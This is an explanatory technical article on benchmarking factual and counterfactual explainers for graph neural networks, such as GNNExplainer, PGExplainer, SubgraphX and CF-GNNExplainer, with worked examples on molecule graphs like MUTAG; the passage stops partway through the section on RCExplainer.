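# Benchmarking factual and counterfactual explainers for graph neural networks: what a fair comparison requires

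## Two ways to explain a graph neural network's prediction

A graph is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. A molecule is a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds, and a citation network is a graph whose nodes are papers. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that predicts something about an input graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. The model computes its prediction from the graph using many learned weights, and a chemist cannot tell which atoms mattered by reading those weights.

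An explainer takes a trained network (the base model) and one input graph, and tries to explain the model's prediction for that graph. A factual explanation is a small part of the graph, called a subgraph, on which the base model still gives the original prediction. A counterfactual explanation is a small set of edits, such as deleting an edge, after which the base model gives a different prediction. The scores reported in papers that propose explainers do not always agree from one paper to the next. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) published *GNNX-BENCH*, which they describe as the first benchmark of counterfactual explainers for graph neural networks. It also covers a larger set of factual explainers.

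### Message passing

In a computer, a graph with $n$ nodes takes the form of two tables. The adjacency matrix $A$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 if not. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node and holds that node's own data, which for an atom might be its chemical element. Four nodes $a, b, c, d$ in a chain, with one feature each, look like this:

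$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

The network works in layers. In each layer, every node receives the current vectors of its neighbours, condenses them into one vector and merges the result with its own. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write layer $k$ in general form as

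$$a_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)}:u\in\mathcal{N}(v)\}\right),\qquad h_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{COMBINE}^{(k)}\left(h_v^{(k-1)},a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $k$ layers, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is its row of $X$. The usual name for this is message passing, and *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) fitted at least eight earlier models into such a scheme.

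In the simplest version, each node in the chain adds its neighbours' values to its own. The first layer then gives $a=1+2=3$, $b=1+2+3=6$, $c=2+3+4=9$ and $d=3+4=7$, and a second layer gives $a=3+6=9$. A real layer also multiplies by weights learned in training and applies a non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero.

Four architectures recur in work on explainers, and they differ mainly in how they combine messages:

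- The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, adds up the vectors of a node and its neighbours after dividing each by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, where a degree is a node's number of edges plus one for the node itself.
- The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu and colleagues takes a plain sum over the neighbours, adds the node's own vector multiplied by $1+\epsilon$, and feeds the total through a small neural network.
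- The graph attention network (GAT), from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, takes a weighted sum, with weights that it computes from the features of the two nodes and scales to add up to one.
- GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, draws a fixed-size random sample of neighbours, pools their vectors (by mean or maximum, for example) and appends the result to the node's own vector before applying the weights.

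The effect of deleting an edge therefore depends on the base model the explainer is applied to. In the adding version, deleting the edge between $b$ and $c$ removes $c$'s contribution to $b$, so $b$'s value after one layer drops from 6 to 3. In a GAT, the deletion also raises the weights of the remaining neighbours, because the weights must add up to one. In GraphSAGE with maximum pooling, the deletion may change nothing if another neighbour has larger values.

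### Whole graphs and single nodes

In graph classification, the base model assigns one label to an entire graph, such as whether a molecule is mutagenic. A step called the readout combines the final vectors of all nodes into one, by summing them or taking the maximum, and another layer turns that vector into a class. In node classification, there is usually one large graph, and the base model predicts a label for each node from that node's final vector. Cora, a standard example, is a network of 2,708 papers in seven subject classes. Graph networks can also predict edges or numerical quantities, and *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) tests explainers on such tasks too, but most of the literature deals with graph and node classification.

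For node classification, an explainer can ignore most of the graph because information travels only one edge per layer. After $L$ layers, a node has received information only from nodes at most $L$ steps away, its $L$-hop neighbourhood. In the chain, the value of $a$ after two layers, written in terms of the original features, is $2\cdot1+2\cdot2+3=9$, which does not include the feature of $d$. Kosan and colleagues call this neighbourhood the inference subgraph and treat it as the input graph for node classification. Their base models for that task have three layers, so the subgraph extends at most three steps from the node. They suspect that this smaller search space is one reason why counterfactual explainers succeed more often on nodes than on whole graphs, where the readout includes every atom and an edit anywhere can affect the prediction.

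The rule has a small exception at the neighbourhood's border. A GCN divides by degrees, and the degree of $c$ includes its edge to $d$. Deleting that edge lowers $c$'s degree from 3 to 2, which raises $c$'s contribution to $b$ from $3/\sqrt{9}=1$ to $3/\sqrt{6}\approx1.22$ before any weights apply. The change reaches $a$ one layer later, although $d$'s feature never does. Cutting out the neighbourhood and recomputing the degrees inside it can therefore give a slightly different model output from the one being explained.

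### The two definitions

Write $\Phi$ for the base model and $\mathcal{G}$ for the input graph. Kosan and colleagues define the task of a factual explainer as finding the smallest subgraph that keeps the prediction:

$$\mathcal{G}_S=\underset{\mathcal{G}'\subseteq\mathcal{G},\ \Phi(\mathcal{G}')=\Phi(\mathcal{G})}{\arg\min}\ \lVert\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{G}')\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{G}')$ is the adjacency matrix of the subgraph, and the norm adds up its entries. That amounts to counting edges (twice over if edges have no direction, which makes no difference to which subgraph is smallest). The task of a counterfactual explainer is to find the nearest graph with a different prediction:

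$$\mathcal{G}^*=\underset{\mathcal{G}'\in\mathbb{G},\ \Phi(\mathcal{G}')\neq\Phi(\mathcal{G})}{\arg\min}\ \mathrm{dist}(\mathcal{G},\mathcal{G}')$$

The set $\mathbb{G}$ contains every graph obtainable by editing $\mathcal{G}$, and the distance is typically the number of edges added or deleted, with the nodes unchanged. With more than two classes, a user can also ask for a particular target class. So "size" means the number of edges kept for a factual explanation and the number of edits made for a counterfactual one.

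Explainers can't always find the smallest explanation of either kind. The molecules in MUTAG, a small dataset that nearly everyone uses, average about 20 edges, which have about a million subsets, so an exhaustive search is still possible. The protein graphs in the same benchmark average about 73 edges, which have about $10^{22}$ subsets, so explainers have to approximate. The smallest explanation also need not be unique. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, note that a carbon ring with an NH₂ group and one with an NO₂ group are both valid explanations of mutagenicity in MUTAG, so a molecule with both could have two correct explanations.

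Taken literally, the factual definition can also pick out a subgraph that explains nothing. A base model assigns some class even to a molecule with all its bonds deleted. If that is the class it gave to the intact molecule, the smallest subgraph that keeps the prediction has no edges. Kosan and colleagues avoid this by comparing factual explainers at fixed numbers of edges.

The counterfactual definition does not require that the new graph could exist. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) adds this requirement, stating that a counterfactual must differ minimally from the input "while remaining plausible".

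### One molecule, two explanations

The MUTAG dataset comes from *Structure-activity relationship of mutagenic aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds*, in which Debnath, Lopez de Compadre and colleagues analysed 188 compounds with results from the Ames test for mutations in bacteria. One of the molecules that Kosan and colleagues examine has a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) on a benzene ring (six carbons). Metabolism converts compounds of this type into more reactive substances, according to *An investigation into pharmaceutically relevant mutagenicity data*. Trained networks can pick up this pattern. For one compound in *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction*, the nitro group pushes the model's output towards "toxic".

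Kosan and colleagues regard the ring together with the nitro group as the correct factual explanation. This explanation has nine edges: six bonds in the ring, one from the ring to the nitrogen, and two from the nitrogen to the oxygens. None of the explainers they ran returned exactly these edges. Several found some of them, and many also marked bonds elsewhere in the molecule.

The counterfactual explanation they regard as correct removes the nitro group, which takes three deletions. The explainer CF² made these deletions, while RCExplainer changed the base model's prediction with a single edit. Under the definition above, one edit is better than three, yet the chemists whom Kosan and colleagues consulted clearly preferred the three because they remove the whole group. This does not show that the definition is wrong, since it concerns the base model, whose prediction did change after one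 edit. The chemists were judging whether the edit makes sense as chemistry, which the definition does not take into account.

These methods are called perturbation-based because they alter the graph and run the base model again. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gave an early taxonomy of these and other families. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the prediction is to each part of the input. Decomposition methods pass the prediction score backwards through the layers and divide it among the inputs. Surrogate methods fit a simple, readable model to the base model's behaviour near one input. GNNX-BENCH does not cover these last three families.

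### Counting successes

The basic scores are shares of a test set. Take $n$ input graphs $\mathcal{G}^1,\dots,\mathcal{G}^n$, and let $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ be 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is the share of graphs for which the explanation subgraph alone still gets the original prediction:

$$\text{Sufficiency}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left(\Phi(\mathcal{G}_S^i)=\Phi(\mathcal{G}^i)\right)$$

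For necessity, remove the explanation and keep the rest. The rest is the residual graph $\mathcal{R}^i$, and necessity is the share of graphs for which it gets a different prediction:

$$\text{Necessity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left(\Phi(\mathcal{R}^i)\neq\Phi(\mathcal{G}^i)\right)$$

An explanation can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups and the base model predicts "mutagenic" whenever at least one is present. Either group alone is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because removing one leaves the other in place. Kosan and colleagues found that factual explainers produce explanations with low necessity, and they point out that these methods are not trained for it.

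Validity belongs to counterfactual explanations. It is the share of inputs for which the explainer does change the prediction:

$$\text{Validity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left(\Phi(\mathcal{G}^{*i})\neq\Phi(\mathcal{G}^i)\right)$$

An input for which the explainer finds no counterfactual counts as a failure. GNNX-BENCH instead reports one minus the validity, which it calls the "sufficiency" of a counterfactual, so lower values are better. On AIDS, a dataset of small molecules, RCExplainer has a sufficiency of 0.91 and therefore a validity of 0.09, which means it found a counterfactual for about one molecule in eleven.

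### What has to be equal

Two benchmarks came before GNNX-BENCH. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) compared explainers on node classification with a score that combines sufficiency and necessity. Agarwal and colleagues built GraphXAI, a library that includes a generator of synthetic graphs with known correct explanations, and used it to test eight explainers, none of them counterfactual. GNNX-BENCH was designed to add four counterfactual explainers and to cover seven perturbation-based factual ones, up from three across the two earlier benchmarks. It was also designed to test whether explanations remain stable when noise is added or the random seed or architecture changes, whether counterfactual graphs follow the rules of their domain, and whether an explanation captures the model or only the data.

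One of the benchmark's results shows why such comparisons need care. The paper that introduced CF² reported that it outperformed CF-GNNExplainer, an explainer for node classification, but Kosan and colleagues found the reverse. On Tree-Grid, a synthetic dataset, CF-GNNExplainer reached a validity of 0.91 and CF² only 0.01. The earlier paper had set the CF² parameter that balances factual against counterfactual reasoning to 0.6, while the benchmark set it to 0, for purely counterfactual reasoning. This change should have helped CF² on a counterfactual test, but it did not. Kosan and colleagues suspect that the method's penalty on large explanations outweighed the rest of its objective. They describe CF-GNNExplainer as consistently better, but on BA-Shapes, another synthetic dataset, CF² has the higher average validity, 0.75 against 0.63, though it makes about three times as many edits.

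A reader of only one of the two papers would be confident in its ranking of the explainers. But a single parameter may have been enough to reverse that ranking, so even using the same base model and test graphs may not make a comparison fair. The ranking also depends on whether one counts successes or edits. The question for any such table is therefore what must have been held equal for a difference in scores to be evidence about the explainers.

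## How factual explainers choose a subgraph

Factual explainers need a way to find a good subgraph without trying every possible one. Kosan and colleagues include five methods built for this purpose: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, Gem, TAGExplainer and SubgraphX. SubgraphX searches among connected sets of nodes. The other four give every edge a score, and the user keeps the edges with the highest scores. Kosan and colleagues also run two counterfactual methods, CF² and RCExplainer, with settings that make them purely factual.

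GNNExplainer and SubgraphX are transductive, meaning they run a new optimisation or search for every input. PGExplainer, Gem and TAGExplainer are inductive. A user trains them once on many inputs, and they then explain each new graph in one quick pass.

### A weight on every edge

GNNExplainer is the oldest of the five. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, start from mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They look for the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the predicted class $Y$:

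$$\max_{G_S}\ MI\left(Y,(G_S,X_S)\right)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,\ X=X_S)$$

$H$ stands for entropy, which is zero when the base model is certain of one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. The first term doesn't depend on the subgraph, so the explainer only needs to minimise the second, the base model's uncertainty when it receives only the subgraph. Taken literally, this objective rewards certainty about any class. A subgraph that makes the model 99% sure of a different class does as well as one that makes it 99% sure of the original class. The version that Ying and colleagues optimise avoids this by fixing the class in advance, normally to the one the model predicted.

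They then replace the choice of edges with a soft mask. Each edge gets a number $M_{jk}$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. The weight multiplies the edge's entry in the adjacency matrix, so an edge with weight 0.5 passes on half of each message. All of this is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust the weights. With the main penalties written out, and $\hat y$ for the original prediction, the loss is

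$$\min_M\ -\log P_\Phi\left(Y=\hat y\mid A\odot\sigma(M),X\right)+\lambda_s\sum_{j,k}\sigma(M_{jk})+\lambda_e\sum_{j,k}H\left(\sigma(M_{jk})\right)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The second term is the size penalty. Ying and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.005, so dropping four full edges saves 0.02, about as much as the first term rises when the model's probability falls from 1 to 0.98. The third term is largest for weights of 0.5 and pushes them towards 0 or 1.

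Ying and colleagues argue that a good weighted graph should lead to a good subgraph. They treat each weight as the probability that its edge belongs to the explanation, independently of the other edges, so the weighted graph is the average of many random subgraphs. They then replace the average loss over those subgraphs with the loss on the weighted graph, which they describe as an upper bound. They justify this with Jensen's inequality, assuming that the loss is convex, but concede that for neural networks it isn't. Even for a convex loss, the inequality makes the loss on the weighted graph at most the average loss over the subgraphs, so a low loss on the weighted graph could still go with a high loss on the subgraphs. The remaining support is their observation that the method often finds good explanations in practice.

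GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over node features. It replaces masked features with values sampled from the data instead of zeros, since zero may itself be informative.

To turn weights into a subgraph, Ying and colleagues remove edges below a threshold and keep the connected piece that contains the explained node, or the largest piece when the task is to classify a whole graph. They choose the highest threshold that leaves at least $K_M$ elements. On real data $K_M$ is 10, and on synthetic data it is the size of the known correct explanation, which reveals a good deal about the answer. The paper describes $K_M$ as a number of nodes in one sentence and as a number of edges in the next. These counts are equal for a ring of six atoms, but a chain of six atoms has only five edges.

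### Cutting the mask

A small example shows what can go wrong at the cut. Node $v$ has value 0 and two neighbours, $p$ with value 3 and $q$ with value −1. Node $q$ has three further neighbours, $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, each with value 3. The base model has two simple adding layers and labels $v$ "positive" with probability $\sigma(h-5)$, where $h$ is the final value of $v$.

On the full graph, the first layer gives $v=0+3-1=2$, $p=3$ and $q=-1+0+9=8$. The second gives $v=2+3+8=13$, so the model is almost certain of "positive". With a weight $w$ on each edge, the final value becomes

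$$h=6w_{vp}-2w_{vq}+3w_{vq}(w_1+w_2+w_3)$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ belong to the edges between $q$ and its outer neighbours. If all weights start at 0.5, a small increase in $w_{vp}$ raises $h$ at a rate of 6, against 2.5 for $w_{vq}$ and 1.5 for each outer edge. Gradient descent therefore raises $w_{vp}$ fastest and the outer weights slowest. Suppose it stops at 0.9 for $v$–$p$, 0.8 for $v$–$q$ and 0.7 for each outer edge. Then $h=5.4-1.6+5.04=8.84$, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.98. By GNNExplainer's own loss this is a good mask.

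Now rank the edges by weight, keep the top $k$ at full strength, delete the rest and run the model again:

| $k$ | Edges kept | Final value of $v$ | Probability of "positive" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $v$–$p$ | 6 | 0.73 | positive |
| 2 | $v$–$p$, $v$–$q$ | 4 | 0.27 | negative |
| 3 | the same and one outer edge | 7 | 0.88 | positive |
| 4 | the same and two outer edges | 10 | 0.99 | positive |
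| 5 | all | 13 | over 0.99 | positive |

The two-edge explanation is insufficient even though the mask behind it was good. The edge $v$–$p$ was sufficient alone, but adding the second-ranked edge, $v$–$q$, changed that. The mask gives $v$–$q$ a high weight because it carries messages from the three outer nodes, and without them it carries only the −1 of $q$. Adding a third edge makes the explanation sufficient again.

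Kosan and colleagues keep the highest-scoring edges for each explainer and find that sufficiency does not always rise as more edges are kept, for example with PGExplainer on MUTAG. Their explanation is that an edge's effect depends on which edges are already included, and the explainer has learned only an approximation of that effect. A benchmark that reports sufficiency at one size can therefore test an explainer at a size where it scores unusually poorly.

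The three outer edges have equal weights, so a strict top-3 cut must pick one of them arbitrarily. Ying and colleagues instead include all tied edges, and a request for three edges would then return five.

### One explainer for many graphs

GNNExplainer learns a separate number for each edge of each input, and none of this carries over to the next graph. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, replaced these numbers with a small neural network that computes them. Their method, PGExplainer, takes the vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ that the base model has computed for an edge's two endpoints and returns a score:

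$$\omega_{ij}=\mathrm{MLP}_\Psi([z_i;z_j])$$

The square brackets mean that the two vectors are concatenated to form the input. For node classification, the input also includes the explained node's vector, since an edge can matter for one node and not for another. The parameters $\Psi$ are the same for every edge of every graph.

Each score sets the probability that its edge belongs to the explanation. Luo and colleagues assume that the edges are independent, as in a type of random graph named after Edgar Gilbert, so the probability of a subgraph is the product of the probabilities of its edges. During training, PGExplainer samples weighted graphs from this distribution, runs the base model on them and adjusts $\Psi$ so that the predictions match the original ones. The sampled weight of an edge is

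$$\hat e_{ij}=\sigma\left(\frac{\log\epsilon-\log(1-\epsilon)+\omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

with $\epsilon$ a random number between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ a "temperature". Near $\tau=0$ almost all weights are close to 0 or 1. Luo and colleagues found that higher temperatures train better and lowered $\tau$ from 5 only to 2. An edge with $\omega=2$ should be in the explanation with probability 0.88, but at $\tau=5$ its median sampled weight is 0.60, and at $\tau=2$ it is 0.73. So PGExplainer, too, learns mostly from half-present edges, and the problem of the cut remains.

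The independence assumption is also a problem for the molecule with two nitro groups. Either group is enough for "mutagenic", so the natural explanation is one or the other. Each group has three bonds, counting the one that attaches it to the ring. If all six bonds have a probability of one half, a random sample contains at least one complete group only 23% of the time. GNNExplainer makes the same assumption but has a separate parameter for each edge, so it can select one group. If the molecule is symmetrical, PGExplainer can't, because the matching atoms have identical vectors and the shared network gives matching bonds identical scores. Keeping the three highest-scoring edges may then return pieces of both groups.

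Once trained, PGExplainer is much faster than GNNExplainer. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports that GNNExplainer took 16.2 seconds per molecule, while PGExplainer took 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training. At those speeds, PGExplainer takes less total time when there are at least 23 molecules to explain. But a single explainer trained for all graphs may fit any one graph less well, and Kosan and colleagues think that transductive methods have a built-in advantage on sufficiency because they optimise on the graph they explain.

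PGExplainer needs access to the base model's internal vectors, and it doesn't explain node features. Luo and colleagues propose a penalty that favours connected explanations but don't use it in the original paper's main experiments. GNNX-BENCH still lists connectivity among the method's constraints.

#### Gem: learning from deletions

Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, wanted an inductive explainer that needs only the base model's outputs. They also objected to how Luo and colleagues had tested PGExplainer. From a set of 4,337 molecules, that test used only the mutagenic ones with an NO₂ or NH₂ group, on the assumption that these groups explain the label. Lin and colleagues counted 97 non-mutagenic molecules with NO₂ and 251 with NH₂.

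Their method, Gem, first measures what each edge contributes by deleting it. With $y$ for the true label, $f$ for the base model and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss it was trained with, the causal contribution of edge $e_j$ is the rise in error:

$$\Delta_{e_j}=\mathcal{L}\left(y,f(G\setminus\{e_j\})\right)-\mathcal{L}\left(y,f(G)\right)$$

Lin and colleagues base this on Granger causality. *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (2025) sets out the original form, a test for time series in which $X$ Granger-causes $Y$ if past values of $X$ improve forecasts of $Y$ beyond what the past of $Y$ already allows. A molecule is not a time series, so Gem adopts only the comparison of a prediction with and without one piece of information.

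Deleting edges one at a time misses redundancy. In the molecule with two nitro groups, no single deletion changes the prediction, so every bond appears to contribute nothing. Gem partly corrects for this by making deletions cumulative. It goes through the edges from lowest to highest contribution, permanently removes any edge whose removal does not raise the error, and tests the next edge on the remaining graph. Once one nitro group is gone, removing bonds from the other raises the error. If the domain requires it, Gem also discards all but the largest connected piece. It then trains an autoencoder to reproduce the subgraphs found for the training graphs. The autoencoder compresses a graph into one vector per node and rebuilds a weighted adjacency matrix from these vectors. To explain a new graph, Gem needs only the autoencoder.

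That last step loses much of the accuracy. When Lin and colleagues feed the base model subgraphs of 15 edges, about half of an average molecule in the 4,337-molecule set, its accuracy is 90.7% on the target subgraphs and 66.3% on those from the trained autoencoder. The comparison is loose, because the targets come from training molecules and the autoencoder's subgraphs from test molecules, but a gap this wide suggests that the autoencoder reproduces its targets rather poorly.

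The use of the true label is a more basic problem, because GNNX-BENCH defines a factual explanation as one that preserves the model's prediction, right or wrong. When the base model is wrong, deleting an edge that supports the wrong prediction lowers the error, so that edge gets a negative contribution and ends up at the bottom of the ranking, even though it explains what the model did. The base model in this experiment was 88.5% accurate, so this affects about one molecule in nine. On NCI1, a set of compounds tested against cancer cells, it affects more than one in five.

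#### TAGExplainer: leaving the task out

Some base models make many predictions at once. One protein dataset has 121 tasks, and PGExplainer would need a separate training run for each. *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by splitting the base model into an embedding model, which turns the graph into vectors, and a small "downstream" model, which turns a vector into a prediction. Its method (TAGE in the paper, TAGExplainer in GNNX-BENCH) has one stage for each part.

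The downstream stage requires no training. It computes the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each entry of the embedding vector, normalises it and keeps the positive values. The resulting vector $p$ marks which entries matter for this prediction. The embedding stage is a network much like PGExplainer's, but it takes $p$ as an extra input, so the same edge can get different scores for different tasks.

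Xie and colleagues train the embedding stage without any task by drawing $p$ at random. The network must pick a subgraph whose embedding, on the entries that $p$ marks, is more similar to the embedding of the full graph than to those of other graphs. They estimate that covering all 121 protein tasks would take a total of 0.83 days with TAGExplainer, 10.7 with PGExplainer and 28 with GNNExplainer.

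GNNX-BENCH lists mutual information as the scoring function of all three, but TAGExplainer measures it between two embeddings and doesn't use the prediction during training. Xie and colleagues consider this a strength. Different embeddings can lead to the same prediction, so matching embeddings is the stricter requirement, and they believe this is why TAGExplainer beat PGExplainer on most of their tests. Those tests, however, measured how far the prediction falls when the explanation is removed. If the goal is a small subgraph that is sufficient for the prediction, the stricter requirement could just as well hurt, because a subgraph may keep the prediction without keeping the embedding, and TAGExplainer's training objective doesn't favor such subgraphs. The method's main advantage also disappears when each base model has only one task, as in GNNX-BENCH. Xie and colleagues also warn that an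 inductive explainer may do badly on graphs unlike those it was trained on, which applies to PGExplainer and Gem too.

### Searching among connected subgraphs

SubgraphX, from Yuan and colleagues, uses no mask and instead removes nodes from the whole graph one at a time, together with their edges. If a removal disconnects the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest connected piece. The possible sequences of removals form a tree, with the full graph at the root and small connected subgraphs at the leaves.

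The tree is far too big to explore completely, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends its effort on promising branches. At each step it chooses the removal with the highest value of

$$Q+\lambda R\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k C_k}}{1+C}$$

$Q$ is the average score of the leaves reached through this removal, and $R$ is the score of the subgraph left immediately after it. $C$ counts how often the search has chosen this removal, and the sum counts all choices made at the same point. The second term shrinks as $C$ grows, so the search tries removals it has rarely chosen early on and later returns to those that led to high scores. After 20 rounds, SubgraphX returns the highest-scoring leaf.

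The score is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. Here the gain is the base model's probability for the predicted class, and the players are the candidate subgraph $\mathcal{G}_i$, taken as one player, and each remaining node. Let the $n$ players join one at a time in some order $\pi$, and let $B_\pi$ be the set of those who join before $\mathcal{G}_i$. With $f(B)$ for the model's output when only the players in $B$ take part, the Shapley value is

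$$\phi(\mathcal{G}_i)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[f(B_\pi\cup\{\mathcal{G}_i\})-f(B_\pi)\right]$$

This is the change in the output when $\mathcal{G}_i$ joins, averaged over all possible joining orders. Suppose the two nitro groups are the only players, and the output is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. The group that joins first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the group that joins second changes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Each group would get the maximum score on sufficiency and zero on necessity. SubgraphX therefore optimises something between the two, so a benchmark that scores it on sufficiency alone measures something it doesn't directly optimise.

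An exact calculation has to cover every possible set of earlier players, which took more than 10 hours for molecules with about 25 atoms. Yuan and colleagues instead sample 100 sets and consider only nodes within as many steps of the subgraph as the base model has layers. This reduces the time to 78 seconds per molecule, still almost five times as long as GNNExplainer takes. The search also considers only 12 nodes for removal at each point. Starting with the best-connected nodes made the search five times faster than starting with the least connected, but the explanations were somewhat worse.

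SubgraphX sets the features of absent players to zero but keeps their edges, because Yuan and colleagues consider the model too sensitive to changes in structure. The search therefore evaluates a different kind of altered graph from the one used in a later sufficiency test. SubgraphX also cannot return two separate groups at opposite ends of a molecule without including the atoms between them.

### What a benchmark has to reconcile

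Keeping the $k$ highest-scoring edges puts most of these methods on a common scale, but it doesn't suit a method that returns a set of nodes. Six connected atoms have five bonds in a chain and six in a ring, so limiting the number of nodes doesn't fix the number of edges. The nodes also have no ranking that could be used to trim the set. Yuan and colleagues suggest taking subgraphs of other sizes from further up the search tree.

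Node features raise a similar difficulty. Nerini and colleagues score edges and features separately and include only explainers that provide both, so GNNExplainer is the only one of these five that qualifies. GNNX-BENCH compares only edges, so it can include all five, but it ignores GNNExplainer's feature explanations. GNNX-BENCH also lists SubgraphX only for graph classification, although Yuan and colleagues applied it to nodes as well.

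| Method | Output | Type | Tasks in the original paper | Explains node features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | soft mask on edges, with an optional feature mask | transductive | graphs, nodes; links described | yes |
| PGExplainer | edge ranking from learned probabilities | inductive | graphs, nodes | no |
| Gem | edge ranking from a rebuilt adjacency matrix | inductive | graphs, nodes; links described | no |
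| TAGExplainer | edge ranking that depends on the task | inductive | graphs, nodes | no |
| SubgraphX | connected node set | transductive | graphs, nodes; links described | no |

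## How counterfactual explainers edit a graph

Kosan and colleagues compare four counterfactual explainers: CF-GNNExplainer, RCExplainer, CF² and CLEAR. CLEAR generates a complete new graph. The other three put a weight on every existing edge, much as GNNExplainer does, and use the weights to choose which edges to delete.

### CF-GNNExplainer: cutting the mask at every step

*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve et al., 2021) explains a node's classification by deleting edges near that node. It multiplies the adjacency matrix elementwise by a matrix $P$, in which a 1 keeps an edge and a 0 deletes it. The base model's weights stay fixed, and for a GCN the method recomputes the degrees after each deletion.

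Like GNNExplainer, the method stores a real number for each edge and applies the sigmoid function, and it then rounds the result to 0 or 1. All the numbers start at 1, where the sigmoid gives 0.73, so the search begins with the intact graph. An edge disappears when its number falls below 0. GNNExplainer cuts its soft mask only once, at the end, but CF-GNNExplainer cuts at every step and runs the base model on the graph that is left. It therefore never returns an edit that works only with half-present edges. The loss is

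$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{pred}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{dist},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{pred}=-\mathbb{1}\left[f(v)=f(\bar v)\right]\cdot\mathcal{L}_{NLL}\left(f(v),g(\bar v)\right)$$

where $f(v)$ is the original prediction for node $v$, $\bar v$ is the same node in the edited graph, and $g$ is the base model treated as a function of $P$. The term $\mathcal{L}_{NLL}$ grows as the model's probability for the original class falls, so the minus sign rewards edits that lower this probability. The indicator switches the term off once the prediction has changed. Only $\mathcal{L}_{dist}$, the number of deleted edges, then remains, and it pushes the search to restore edges. The method runs for a fixed number of steps and returns the smallest counterfactual it came across.

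In the small graph used earlier to show the problem with soft masks, node $v$ has neighbours $p$ and $q$, node $q$ has three outer neighbours, and the base model labels $v$ "positive" if its final value is above 5. On the full graph the value is 13. No single deletion changes the label, since the value is 7 without $v$–$p$, 6 without $v$–$q$ and 10 without one of the outer edges. Deleting $v$–$p$ and $v$–$q$ together lowers it to 0, and deleting $v$–$p$ and any outer edge lowers it to 4, so there are four smallest counterfactuals. At the start of the search, the derivative of $v$'s value with respect to the edge weight is 7 for $v$–$q$, 6 for $v$–$p$ and 3 for each outer edge. If we ignore the distance term, gradient descent first deletes $v$–$q$ and then $v$–$p$. The user sees only this counterfactual and isn't told that there are three others.

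### RCExplainer: boundaries that many graphs share

CF-GNNExplainer computes each node's explanation from scratch. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues argue in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) that an explanation fitted to a single graph easily picks up that graph's noise. Their method, RCExplainer, first looks for decision boundaries shared by many graphs.

The last layers of a base model assign a class to each graph's vector. If the model uses only piecewise linear functions, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, the boundary between classes consists of flat pieces. RCExplainer samples training graphs and, for each one, calculates one flat boundary, $w\cdot x+b=0$, from the gradient of the gap between the two highest class scores. It then selects boundaries that together enclose a decision region, a space containing many training graphs with the same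 prediction and few with any other. RCExplainer sets aside the graphs that share this prediction and repeats the procedure until every training graph belongs to a region.

A small neural network then takes the vectors of an edge's two endpoints, as in PGExplainer, and returns a weight $M_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. These weights define two graphs. $G_\theta$ gives each edge the weight $M_{ij}$, and $G'_\theta$ gives it $1-M_{ij}$, so the two stand in for the explanation and the residual graph. With $\alpha$ for the balancing weight that Bajaj and colleagues call $\lambda$, the training loss is

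$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{G}\left\{\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{same}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{opp}+\beta\,\mathcal{R}_{sparse}+\mu\,\mathcal{R}_{discrete}\right\}$$

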